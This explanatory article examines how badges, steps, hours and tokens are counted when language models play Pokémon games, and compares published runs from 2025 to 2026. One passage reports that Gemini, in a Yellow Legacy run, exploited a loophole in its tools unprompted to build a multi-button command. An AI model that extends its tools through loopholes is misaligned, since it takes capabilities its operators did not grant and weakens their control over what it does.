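# Step counts and completion times as measures of AI progress in Pokémon games

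## How language models play Pokémon, and who keeps count

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are role-playing games for the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console of the 1990s. The player guides a young trainer around a map, catching creatures called Pokémon and training them to battle those of other trainers. Since February 2025, AI companies and independent programmers have let large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) play these games and several of their successors, often live on the streaming site Twitch. They report how many badges a model won, how many steps it took and how many hours passed. Companies, journalists and forum users cite these figures as evidence that newer models are better than older ones.

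### The course of the games

Red and Blue share one story and one map, and differ mainly in which creatures appear. The game opens in the trainer's bedroom in Pallet Town. The trainer leaves the house, picks a first Pokémon from the three that Professor Oak offers, fights a rival, fetches a parcel from the next town, and crosses a forest to Pewter City, which has the first gym. Each of the eight gyms has a leader, and the trainer wins a badge by beating that leader. Observers can record progress at milestones, which are fixed events such as entering a town or winning a badge. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), a test that times models on nine games, counts 13 milestones before the first badge.

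Several badges also let the trainer use certain moves outside battle to cut down small trees, cross water or push boulders. Without those moves, large parts of the world stay closed. Models tend to lose time in the areas between gyms. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists some of these areas: the Rocket Hideout, where floor tiles spin the trainer across the room; the Safari Zone, where the trainer has to leave after a set number of paces; and the long maze of Route 13.

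After earning the eighth badge, the player crosses Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles, to reach the Elite Four. The player must beat these four strong trainers one after another and then face the Champion. A loss to any of these five trainers sends the player back to the first. Beating the Champion puts the team into the Hall of Fame, and projects that play Red or Blue normally count a run (one attempt by one model from a fresh start) as complete at that point.

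Players can complete some of the mid-game gyms in a different order from the badge numbering, and they can skip some dungeons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, finished Pokémon Blue twice in 2025. In the first run it reached Cinnabar Island, home of the seventh gym, by water from Pallet Town, and in the second it went through the difficult, optional Seafoam Islands. To plot both runs on one chart, Google had to choose an order for the milestones, and it used the second run's order wherever the two conflicted.

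Later games in the series follow the same pattern but are longer. *Pokémon Crystal*, for the Game Boy Color, has sixteen badges. The credits roll after the player earns the first eight and defeats the Elite Four and a Champion. The game then opens the region from *Red* and *Blue*, which has eight more gyms and a hidden final opponent named Red. A claim that a model "beat Crystal" can therefore refer to either reaching the credits or defeating Red much later. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro earned all sixteen badges and defeated Red.

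*Pokémon Emerald*, for the Game Boy Advance, again has eight badges, an Elite Four and a Champion, with a new region and a somewhat longer story. *FireRed* is a 2004 remake of Red for the same console, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model to regular users*. It follows the original course with redrawn graphics and adds islands that the player explores mostly after beating the Champion. A player with eight badges has therefore nearly finished Red, Emerald or FireRed but is only halfway through Crystal.

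### One round of play

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot press buttons, and it retains no information between requests, so anything it needs from earlier must be sent again. To make up for these limits, software called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold, shows the model the game, stores its notes, offers it tools and turns its replies into button presses. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer.

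At the start of Red, for example, the trainer stands in an upstairs bedroom with a staircase in the upper right-hand corner. The harness captures the screen. In most projects it also reads data from the emulated console's memory, such as the current map's name and the trainer's coordinates. It sends this to the model with standing instructions that explain the controls and set the goal of winning the game. The model reasons in text that the stairs are up and to the right, and ends its reply with a command such as "right, right, up". The harness extracts the command, presses the buttons, waits for the picture to settle and captures the screen again to begin the next round.

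If the trainer walked into a table, the new picture looks just like the old one, and the model has to infer that the move failed. The way out of the house is a mat at the bottom edge of the downstairs room. It looks little like a door, and the model has to move the trainer onto it and then press "down" once more. A person who has never seen the game gets outside in moments. In the tests behind *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic's post on a new reasoning mode for its models, Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house.

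The public descriptions of individual projects follow this outline closely. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the information page of the project that played Blue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes a loop of seven stages. The harness takes a screenshot and fetches the game data, lays a grid over the picture to help with distances, and sends the result to the model. The model either answers directly or passes the problem to a specialised helper, a second copy of Gemini with its own instructions for finding paths or solving boulder puzzles. The harness then reads the chosen button, presses it and starts again. A harness can also add stages to this loop. According to the account that *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints from Google's report, another copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, criticised it and tried to point out hallucinations, or false claims the model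 had made about the game.

A round can also be much simpler. In July 2026, qingze, a blogger and Pokémon fan, published a harness of about 800 lines in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page*. Each turn, the harness sent Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only a screenshot and the model's own notes, followed by a fixed question about what to do next. It provided no grid or data from the console's memory. The model could only press buttons or rewrite its notes.

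A harness sends information to the model thousands of times, and the images and old replies soon fill the model's context, the limited amount of text and images it can take in for a single reply. Providers also charge for context by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads and writes. Harnesses therefore replace older material with a summary. Gemini Plays Pokémon did so roughly every 100 actions in its second run, and qingze's harness did so every 20 turns. Many projects also let the model keep notes that survive each clearing, so that it doesn't have to rediscover, for example, that a ledge can only be jumped from above.

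Notes can also do harm. In one of qingze's earlier trials, a small model wrote down that movement in every direction failed. It relied on that note for more than 1,800 further turns, even though the screen showed otherwise, until qingze gave up on the run. Playing for this long tests whether a model can keep a usable record of its own past, which is a separate skill from choosing sensible moves. This is much of why developers of AI agents took an interest in Pokémon.

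### How a game became a yardstick

Programmers had set machine-learning systems to play games for decades before a chart made Pokémon a common measure for language models. Anthropic published the chart on 24 February 2025 with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizontal axis showed the number of actions the model had taken, and the vertical axis listed milestones of Pokémon Red in order. Earlier Sonnet models got stuck at the early milestones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet defeated three gym leaders. It played through tens of thousands of interactions, using a basic memory, screen pixels, and tools for pressing buttons and moving around.

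The chart succeeded partly because it could distinguish between models that had all failed to finish the game, whereas a pass/fail score would have given them all zero, and partly because anyone who had owned a Game Boy could understand it more easily than a percentage on a test of graduate-level science. But the post didn't give the number of attempts per model and described the harness in only one sentence, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison or tell how much luck had affected it.

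Other developers immediately took up the idea. Google included a section on Pokémon in its Gemini 2.5 report, with a similar chart that used hours instead of Anthropic's actions. In June 2026, Anthropic was still using the series to introduce a model, announcing that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". This time, as qingze complained, Anthropic did not publish the step count, cost or number of attempts, or release the harness.

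### Who runs the projects

Most public step counts and completion times come from three projects, and in each one the person who built the harness also runs the game and does the counting.

Claude Plays Pokémon is the oldest of these projects. Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon*, a podcast interview from March 2025, introduces David Hershey of Anthropic as its creator, and MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) lists him as a member of technical staff there. The project began with Pokémon Red and has streamed successive Claude models' attempts on Twitch. Hershey has also released a simplified version of the harness for others to build on. Since he works for the company whose models he tests, the project's figures are in-house, though viewers could follow Claude's progress on the stream, including the time it spent stuck in a cave.

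Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March 2025, imitating Hershey's stream. He chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he had known. He has since moved on to other titles, and *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race between two Google models. Google included his results in its technical report, but Zhang was more cautious about them. On the project's page he asked viewers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark for how well an LLM can play Pokémon", and explained that Claude and Gemini had different tools and received different information.

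GPT Plays Pokémon does the same for OpenAI's models. An independent developer known as Clad3815 runs it, also on Twitch. It drew wide attention in August 2025, when GPT-5 finished Red in about a third of the steps that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had needed. The technology press covered the result in articles such as TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI*.

No outside body sets rules for the three AI projects. Each operator decides what the model sees, what counts as a step, when to intervene and where the game ends. Human speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, agree on categories and starting conditions, and other members of the community verify a run before it enters the leaderboard. The AI projects instead have public video, which lets a patient viewer check a claim but does not make two claims comparable.

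### How long a person takes

A child playing Red or Blue for the first time is usually estimated to take 20 to 40 hours, though nobody seems to have measured this carefully. qingze puts an ordinary human playthrough of FireRed at about 25 hours, also without a source. These estimates are good enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run through Blue took 406.5 hours, about sixteen times the 25-hour estimate, including the time the model spent composing its replies.

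The speedrun record for Red is at the other extreme. TweakTown gives it as 1 hour and 44 minutes. A time this long is for play without glitches, since speedrunners who exploit programming errors can reach the end of the game in minutes and keep separate records for those runs. TweakTown also mentions that a human could finish in about 2,000 steps, but it presents the number as hearsay and does not define a step, so the number is a poor reference point.

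Fujinuma and colleagues give a firmer human figure, but only for the opening stretch. They cite a record of about 40,435 frames to the first badge in Blue, taken from a verified run. The Game Boy refreshes its screen just under 60 times a second, and each refresh is one frame, so the record is a little over 11 minutes. The fastest model in their test, Claude Opus 5, needed 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes. The speedrunner had memorised the route, and a child playing for the first time would be much slower.

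## What badges, steps, hours and tokens each count

Badges measure how far a run got, while steps, hours and tokens measure how much the model used to get there. A claim such as "GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps" combines the two, and both parts need careful reading because operators use words like "finished" and "steps" to mean different things.

### Badges and other milestones

A badge count is the number of gym leaders the model has beaten. It means the same thing on every harness, and anyone watching the stream can check it. A model with five badges has generally got further than one with three, but the count doesn't show how much further.

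Speedrunners earn badges at fairly even intervals. The record pace to the first badge is about 11 minutes. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that rewrites its own instructions and tools during play, gives a record pace of 43 minutes to the third badge of Red.

Language models progress much less evenly, because they can stay stuck for days at one obstacle. Karten and colleagues report that in Crystal, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell into a loop of bad assumptions at a lighthouse and spent 16,403 turns before it won the Fog Badge, the fourth of sixteen. Gemini 3 Pro finished the whole game in 24,178 turns on the same harness, according to AIgazine's *Gemini 3 Pro beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 turns*.

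A badge count also stops rising before the game is over. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Speedruns Pokémon*, an article on a gaming site, reports that GPT-5 was at Victory Road with all eight badges after 3,985 steps. If that is right, 38% of its 6,470 steps came after the last badge. A Gemini model playing Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of *Pokémon Yellow*, spent more than 22,000 turns at the Elite Four with no badge left to win. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Gemini 3 Pro's final battle in Crystal lasted seven hours.

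Researchers fill some of these gaps with other milestones. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a test of whether models learn while they play, adds the first Pokémon and the Elite Four to the eight badges, for a total of ten milestones. *Continual Harness* uses 18 milestones in Red and 31 in Emerald, but both lists end at the third badge. A model that reaches 100% of the Emerald milestones has therefore won three of the eight badges.

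A milestone also doesn't show how the model knew where to go. In *GameBoyWorlds*, an agent playing Red aimed for the meeting with Professor Oak from the first frame. In Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game with a different map, the same system never tried to leave the starting town in its first 100 steps, and it never got a Pokémon. Early progress in Red evidently depends a good deal on what models have read about the game.

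### Steps, actions and turns

Two research papers with the same lead author define their units clearly but use different ones. *The PokéAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a competition to reach the first badge in Emerald, counts one action each time the agent sends button presses to the emulator, whether it sends one press or thirty. *Continual Harness* counts each button press separately, so the reply "A, A, down" counts as three.

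The definitions are looser on the public streams. On the information page of *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Joel Zhang gives the interval between summaries in "actions" and the interval between critiques in "turns", but defines neither term. His description of the game loop suggests that an action is one pass through the loop. But Gemini could also plot a path or ask a helper for one, and Zhang doesn't explain whether walking that path counted as one action or many.

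He also doesn't say whether calls to the helpers count toward the total. In his loop the helper replies before the harness presses any button, so a call probably adds nothing. The second Blue run took 36,801 actions. If a turn is the same as an action, a critique every 25 turns and a summary every 100 come to about 1,840 more replies, equal to 5% of the action count. Calls to the pathfinder and the boulder helper would be extra, and these may have involved far more reasoning than an ordinary move.

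Anthropic's February 2025 chart counted "actions" without defining them. The unit may have changed since then. In *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an outside analysis of the first stream, michaelyliu6 warns that the project later appeared to have new tools and probably new prompts. Zhang says Claude had an automatic navigation tool that Gemini lacked. If the operator counts each use of that tool as one action, one Claude action could cover a whole walk.

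Press reports of GPT-5's record in GPT Plays Pokémon don't define a step either. Forum users who follow the streams refer to "reasoning steps", which suggests one step per reply. Karten and colleagues ask whether GPT-5's count covers the same mechanics as the other projects' counts, but don't answer.

Step counts can also differ in whether they include replies that press no buttons. *Continual Harness*, by Karten and colleagues, describes later Gemini runs in which the model could also edit a notepad and write its own tools. A reply that did only this would not count as an action in the PokéAgent competition, since no button press reached the emulator. If a project counts every reply, a model that takes careful notes would look slower there than in the competition.

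The size of a step matters more than any of these details. If the trainer has to walk ten tiles to a door, the walk takes ten steps on a harness that accepts one button press per reply, but only one step on a harness that accepts a list of presses. The route and the presses sent to the emulator are the same in both cases. A drop in steps can therefore come from a change to the harness, or from a model that makes fuller use of the list, without any improvement in the route.

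Step size can even change during a run. In the Yellow Legacy run, Gemini found a loophole in its tools and, without being asked, turned it into a general command for pressing a whole sequence of buttons. Turns from before and after such a change are not the same unit. Larger steps aren't cheating, since planning a long sequence correctly takes skill, and a wrong turn early on can waste every press after it.

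Counting button presses removes this problem, so Karten and colleagues used it in *Continual Harness* to compare a bare harness that sends one button at a time with others that send several. But a press into a wall counts as much as a press that wins a battle, and the count leaves out thinking. It also leaves out the work of a second process that, in their experiments, regularly reviewed the play and rewrote the harness.

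Fujinuma and colleagues count game frames. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, so a badge count would rank them equal. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140, about 1.8 and 3 times as many as Opus 5. A frame count includes detours, needless battles and slow menus, regardless of how many button presses each reply contains, but it excludes thinking time if the emulator pauses while the model thinks.

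### GPT-5's 6,470 steps are not footsteps

TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* describes GPT-5's 6,470 steps as "how many steps the main character, Red, had to make", and so appears to treat the number as paces walked by the trainer. TweakTown credits this report with spotting the record.

The 6,470 figure almost certainly counts the model's rounds of play. It keeps rising during battles, menus and conversations, when the model has to reply but the trainer stands still. And if the harness accepts a route as one reply, a single step can move the trainer across a whole map. So the figure isn't even a rough estimate of the distance walked. It also isn't comparable with the 2,000 human steps that TweakTown mentions, since a human player doesn't send replies to a harness.

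Both outlets also described a difference in steps as a difference in time. TechRadar called GPT-5's 6,470 steps "almost a third of the time" that o3 had needed, and TweakTown called GPT-5 three times as quick. GPT-5 used about 36% of o3's 18,184 steps, but TechRadar reported that GPT-5 took around seven days and o3 took over 15, which makes GPT-5 a little more than twice as quick.

### From steps to hours

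Wall-clock time is the real time from the start of a run to a milestone. Of all the measures, it is the closest to what somebody waiting for the result would notice. It favours models that answer quickly, and it also depends on how busy the provider's servers are. It relates to the step count as follows:

**wall-clock time = steps × (thinking time + execution time) + downtime**

Thinking time is the average wait for a reply, including time the main model spends waiting for any helper. Execution time is how long the harness takes to press the buttons and wait for the screen to settle. Downtime covers outages, crashes and pauses by the operator. The emulator in *Continual Harness* advances the game by 120 frames, or about two seconds, each time the agent gets a new view. With pauses of that length, most of the time is thinking or waiting if a step of one or two presses takes half a minute.

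Dividing the total time by the number of steps gives the average time per step, including a share of any downtime that wasn't subtracted from the total. Forum users who followed the streams tallied the times below for the Gemini runs. The turn count for Crystal comes from AIgazine, and the figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from TechRadar.

| Run | Time | Steps | Average seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
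| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | 816 hours | about 106,500 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | 406.5 hours | 36,801 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | about 424.5 hours | 24,178 | 63 |
| o3, Red | over 15 days | 18,184 | at least 71 |
| GPT-5, Red | about 7 days | 6,470 | 93 |

Gemini's second Blue run took 65% fewer actions than its first, but only 50% fewer hours. At the first run's pace, the second run's 36,801 actions would have taken about 282 hours. They took about 125 hours longer because the average time per action was higher. The newer version of the model may have thought for longer, each action may have done more, or the service may have been down more often. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

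The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini also shrinks when measured in hours instead of steps. Gemini's second run took 5.7 times as many steps as GPT-5's run through the nearly identical Red, but only 2.4 times as many hours. GPT-5 averaged 93 seconds per step, which suggests that it thought longer or did more in each one. That may explain much of its low step count.

The average of 93 seconds per step is only a rough figure, because the seven days behind it are uncertain. TechRadar gives no start or finish time, and *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Speedruns Pokémon* says, also loosely, that GPT-5 took "just a week" to reach Victory Road, at step 3,985. That would be about 152 seconds per step, and at that pace the full game would have taken more than eleven days.

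Downtime may have inflated the Crystal average. Hacker News users discussing *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* quote Zhang as writing that Gemini 3 Pro was often overloaded, with long periods of downtime that were mostly absent with its predecessor. If the 424.5 hours include those periods, a typical turn took less than 63 seconds.

Averages also hide large variations in time per turn within a run. During the Yellow Legacy run, Gemini wrote a tool for working a menu and then repeatedly called it in the wrong format. Karten and colleagues report that the loop lasted 1,003 turns and about three and a half hours. That is roughly 13 seconds per turn, less than half the average of either Blue run. A loop of quick, nearly identical replies like this one raises the step count proportionally more than the hours.

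In some tests, such as the PokéAgent competition, the game keeps running while the agent reasons, so a slow reply hurts the agent's play as well as adding to its completion time. The team that took the fewest actions in that competition finished only fifth by time.

### Tokens and cost

A token count comes closer to measuring effort than a step count does, because it includes the model's reasoning. A complete count also includes the tokens used by helpers. But it combines the text a model reads with the text it writes, and in these games the model reads far more than it writes.

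Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens in Crystal, according to the Hacker News discussion, or about 78,000 for each of its 24,178 turns. At 63 seconds per turn, the model would have had to write more than 1,200 tokens a second to produce them all itself, much faster than a model of that kind normally writes. Most of the total must be text that the harness sent repeatedly, such as instructions, notes and earlier replies. An operator can therefore cut the token count by summarising more often, without changing how well the model plays.

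The cost depends on the same split between input and output tokens. One Hacker News user multiplied the 1.88 billion tokens by Google's output price of $12 per million and got $22,560. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog, lists input at $2 per million for prompts under 200,000 tokens. At those prices, the total would be $3,760 if all the tokens were input, or about $4,700 if one in twenty were output.

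Providers also discount cached input, which is text they have recently processed and can reuse. Karten and colleagues price it at 25% of the normal rate. If all the input in the last example qualified, the bill would drop to about $2,000, less than a tenth of the figure in the discussion. These are list prices, and according to one forum post, the operators of the three main streams get their tokens for free.

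Counting dollars shows how expensive it is for a model to get stuck. *Research Notes*, an account of private trials on Red, cites cost as a reason against running Claude through Mt. Moon, the cave after the first gym. The run would take about 50,000 steps and $1,500, or 3 cents a step, and the player would still have only one badge at the end.

A low cost can also mean that the model didn't get far. In *Continual Harness*, the small model Gemini 3 Flash-Lite cost $11 on the bare harness but reached 20% of the Emerald milestones. Prices also change, so the same tokens can cost a different amount a year later. If a report gives input, cached input and output tokens separately, readers can work out the cost at current prices.

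### What to ask of a quoted figure

Readers first need to know what a "step" is, since it could be a reply, a button press or something else. The operator should state how much one reply may do and whether replies from helpers count. If the report also gives a duration, dividing it by the step count gives a quick check. Two runs that average 30 and 90 seconds per step probably differ in more than the model's skill.

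A run's count also depends on when it starts. Zhang launched Gemini's second Blue run on 17 May 2025, then reset it on 22 May so that it could begin alongside a new Claude run. Counting from the first launch would add about 120 hours. The count can also leave out earlier work. In some of the *Continual Harness* experiments, the game restarted from the beginning but the model kept tools and notes from an earlier run. On Red, a model that continued to refine them needed fewer button presses to reach each milestone.

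The choice of end point can change a figure just as much. GPT-5's run through Pokémon Red took 3,985 steps to reach Victory Road and 6,470 to reach the Champion. Pokémon Crystal has two possible end points that are even further apart.

Finally, anyone reporting a time in hours or days should say whether it includes downtime. If GPT-5's seven days on Red included one day of outages, its average would be 80 seconds per step instead of 93.

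## The published runs from 2025 onward

Language models finished at least ten runs of Pokémon games between May 2025 and July 2026. Written accounts give a total step count for only five of them, all in 2025. Most of the unfinished runs were by Claude models, none of which completed Pokémon Red until May 2026.

The figures come from sources of very different quality. Google published the times of Gemini's two runs through Blue in its technical report, and the technology press reported the step counts of OpenAI's models. Viewers documented most of the later Claude runs. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (Bradshaw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote, covers Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, a short post on the same forum, describes how far Opus 4.5 had got in early 2026.

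Other runs appear only in passing. iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic's Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025) reports a demonstration by Anthropic. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a Pokémon run in an article about other games. The blogger qingze, who signs a later post as Qingze Hu, has played two short runs with Claude Fable 5 and describes the second in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*.

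Steps in the table are in each project's own unit. A dash means the row's sources contain no figure, and "forum tally" means a count that forum users took from the streams.

| Date | Model | Game | Operator | Furthest milestone | Steps | Hours | Finished | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Anthropic, in-house | Third badge | about 35,000 | — | No | Forum tally |
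| Spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Claude Plays Pokémon | Third badge | over 200,000 | — | No | Forum tally |
| Mar–May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (first run) | Blue | Gemini Plays Pokémon | Champion | about 106,500 | 813 | Yes | *Gemini 2.5*; forum tally |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Red | Anthropic | — | — | 24 | No | iPhone in Canada |
| May–June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (second run) | Blue | Gemini Plays Pokémon | Champion | 36,801 | 406.5 | Yes | *Gemini 2.5*; forum tally |
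| By Aug 2025 | o3 | Red | GPT Plays Pokémon | Champion | 18,184 | over 360 | Yes | TechRadar |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | GPT Plays Pokémon | Champion | 6,470 | about 168 | Yes | TechRadar |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | Gemini Plays Pokémon | End of game | — | — | Yes | Karten and colleagues |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Gemini Plays Pokémon | 16 badges, Red | 24,178 | about 424.5 | Yes | AIgazine; Quantum Zeitgeist; forum tally |
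| Nov–Dec 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crystal | Gemini Plays Pokémon | Fourth badge | disputed | — | Probably not | Quantum Zeitgeist |
| Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Claude Plays Pokémon | Eight badges, Victory Road | 230,000 at last report | — | No | *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* |
| From Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Claude Plays Pokémon | Victory Road | about 30,000 to get there | — | No | Bradshaw |
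| About Mar 2026 | Gemini, version not named | Blue | Gemini Plays Pokémon | Champion | — | — | Yes | Bradshaw |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Claude Plays Pokémon | Champion | — | — | Yes | Bradshaw |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Anthropic, in-house | End of game | — | — | Yes | Anthropic, quoted by Hu |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Hu | First badge | 2,000 (cap) | 6.75 | No | Hu |
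| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | GPT Plays Pokémon | End of game | — | — | Yes | OpenAI |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Sapphire | Hu | — | 2,000 (cap) | 7.2 | No | Hu |

According to Bradshaw's post, the models on the main streams all played modified versions of Red and Blue with added colour. Zhang used a fan-made patch that makes Blue look like the next generation of games.

### Claude from Red to FireRed

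Claude 3.7 Sonnet has two results on Red that are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's in-house run, it won its third badge after about 35,000 actions. The public run on Twitch also reached three badges, and the operator stopped it after more than 200,000 actions. That total includes everything the model did after winning the third badge, so the gap between the two figures overstates how much slower the public run was. Hu attributes the 35,000 figure to the public stream, which doesn't fit the forum tally.

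One stall accounts for nearly half of the actions in the public run. Claude obtained Flash, a move that lights up dark caves, at about 118,000 actions. Roughly 500 hours later, it had taken about 215,000 actions and was still stuck. That is about 19 seconds per action, so 200,000 actions at the same pace would take a little over 1,000 hours.

The stream restarted with Claude 4 on 22 May 2025. iPhone in Canada, citing Wired, reports that the new model played Red by itself for 24 hours. The 24-hour figure alone doesn't show how far the model got, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already played in public for weeks. One forum user who followed the streams judged Claude Opus 4 only somewhat better than earlier models.

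Opus 4.5 has the most detailed record of any Claude model on Red. According to Bradshaw, it took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., a tall office building where the player has to find a key card lying on the ground in a remote area. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless, often failed to notice them, and passed over the card several times after seeing it. It needed just over 50,000 steps to get through the building, more than it had taken for the whole game up to that point.

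The Safari Zone, which viewers had expected to be the hardest part, took only about 8,000 steps. The mansion on Cinnabar Island then took 112,000. Its switches open some barriers and close others, and Opus 4.5 kept writing down wrong conclusions about which switch did what. The two buildings together account for about 70% of the 230,000 steps in the table. The model crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, whereas *Research Notes* reports about 50,000 for an earlier Claude in private trials.

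*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* also describes a planning error that doesn't show up in the badge count. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, the model left behind a set of gold teeth that it needed to trade for the move that pushes boulders. It couldn't finish the game without that move, so it had to go back later, which it did quickly using its own notes.

Opus 4.5 won all eight badges and reached Victory Road, but got stuck in the boulder puzzles. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two weeks after Opus 4.5 entered the cave, and the operator restarted the stream with the new model. The 230,000 steps are the last reported count of an unfinished run, and so only a lower bound on what Opus 4.5 would have needed to complete Red.

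Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. In a post on harness design that Hu quotes, Anthropic reports that the same model had three badges after 14,000 steps, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town at that step count.

The 30,000 steps are not a completion figure, because Opus 4.6 stayed in Victory Road for months and never finished the game. Victory Road requires the player to push boulders onto floor switches, which Bradshaw reports the model couldn't see. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. A commenter on the post disagreed about the cause, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the tile looked different but took it for an item or a decoration and ignored it.

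In May 2026, fifteen months after Anthropic's first chart, Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Red. For this run David Hershey had added a tool that enlarges part of the screen and another that stores screenshots. The harness also accepted longer sequences of button presses in one step. In other respects it gave less help, because Hershey had removed some visual hints, some general advice in the instructions, and a second copy of Claude that criticised the play.

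Bradshaw's post charts the steps that Opus 4.7 took to reach each milestone, but doesn't state a total. One commenter objected that the longer button sequences saved so many steps that Opus 4.7 had probably used more button presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. The commenter also pointed out that the line rises steadily only because of how the chart orders the milestones. Opus 4.7 often gave up on a dungeon, did something elsewhere and came back, so it completed several tasks in parallel.

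The next Claude result is Fable 5's vision-only run through FireRed, which Anthropic announced in June 2026 with a 52-second time-lapse video. Hu tested the claim on 13 July with a Chinese fan translation of the game. In the test, Fable 5 had its first Pokémon by turn 72, reached Pewter City by turn 1,381 and won the first badge by turn 1,785. The test ended at its cap of 2,000 turns, took 6 hours and 45 minutes, and cost $73.50.

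Hu used this run to estimate the cost of a whole game. The in-game clock had advanced only about 19 minutes in 2,000 turns, and a person needs about 25 hours to finish. From this, Hu expected a full run to take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the "low four figures". Scaling up from the 19 minutes gives much higher numbers, about 158,000 turns and $5,800. The clock reading is also puzzling, because Hu says the game ran in real time without pausing, and the session lasted almost seven hours. The estimate therefore can't replace the step count that Anthropic left out.

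In August, Hu gave Fable 5 the same number of turns in *Pokémon Sapphire*, which is set in the same region as *Emerald*. The run cost $93.87 and lasted 7 hours and 11 minutes. Hu writes that the model played faster than in *FireRed*. This must refer to progress in the game, since the average turn took slightly longer.

### OpenAI's models

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are the simplest series. Both models finished Red on GPT Plays Pokémon. TechRadar gives their times only in rough numbers of days, which the table converts to hours to match the other runs.

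TechRadar's headline also claims that Claude and Gemini "aren't even close" to GPT-5's record. No Claude model had finished the game by then, so it had no completion time to compare. Gemini had finished Blue, but with Zhang's harness and counting method.

TechRadar reported that Crystal would be the next game after the Red run. A time of 108 hours for GPT-5.1 on Crystal also circulates, but without a step count or any indication of which of the game's two end points the model reached. No one has linked this figure to the stream or to a statement by the operator, so it is unconfirmed and left out of the table.

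The latest claim is from OpenAI, which wrote on 29 July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness on the GPT Plays Pokémon stream. OpenAI cites the run to show that the model is good at games, in an article that blames harness settings for poor scores on another benchmark. The article gives no step count or completion time for FireRed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made almost the same claim about the same game, and their published statements do not show which model was quicker. Outsiders can check OpenAI's claim more fully, because GPT-5.6 Sol played on a public stream where viewers could follow the run and count the steps. Anthropic showed Fable 5's run only as a short time-lapse.

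### Gemini on Blue, Yellow Legacy and Crystal

Gemini's two runs on Blue are the best documented, because both their operator, Zhang, and Google described them. The first began on 28 March 2025 with an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and ended on 2 May. Zhang was still developing the harness and changed it whenever the model ran into difficulties. He says on his *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page that he gave the model no walkthroughs, but that he did give it one specific hint, to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

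The second run used a newer version of the model, which Google labelled 05-06. Zhang planned no interventions and said he would restart the run if a fault in the system left the model hopelessly stuck. *Gemini 2.5* describes this run as fully autonomous, with a fixed harness. Zhang's page is mostly consistent with that description, but its account of the restart on 22 May is unclear. He mentions "minor harness improvements" over the attempt he had just abandoned, then writes a few lines later that prompts and tools hadn't changed, though he may mean only the period after the restart.

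Forum users recorded that Gemini needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion at the end of that run, partly because its team was weaker than in the first run. After some defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown directly to the Elite Four. It also failed to use items that would have revived its only strong Pokémon. The 406.5 hours include all of this time.

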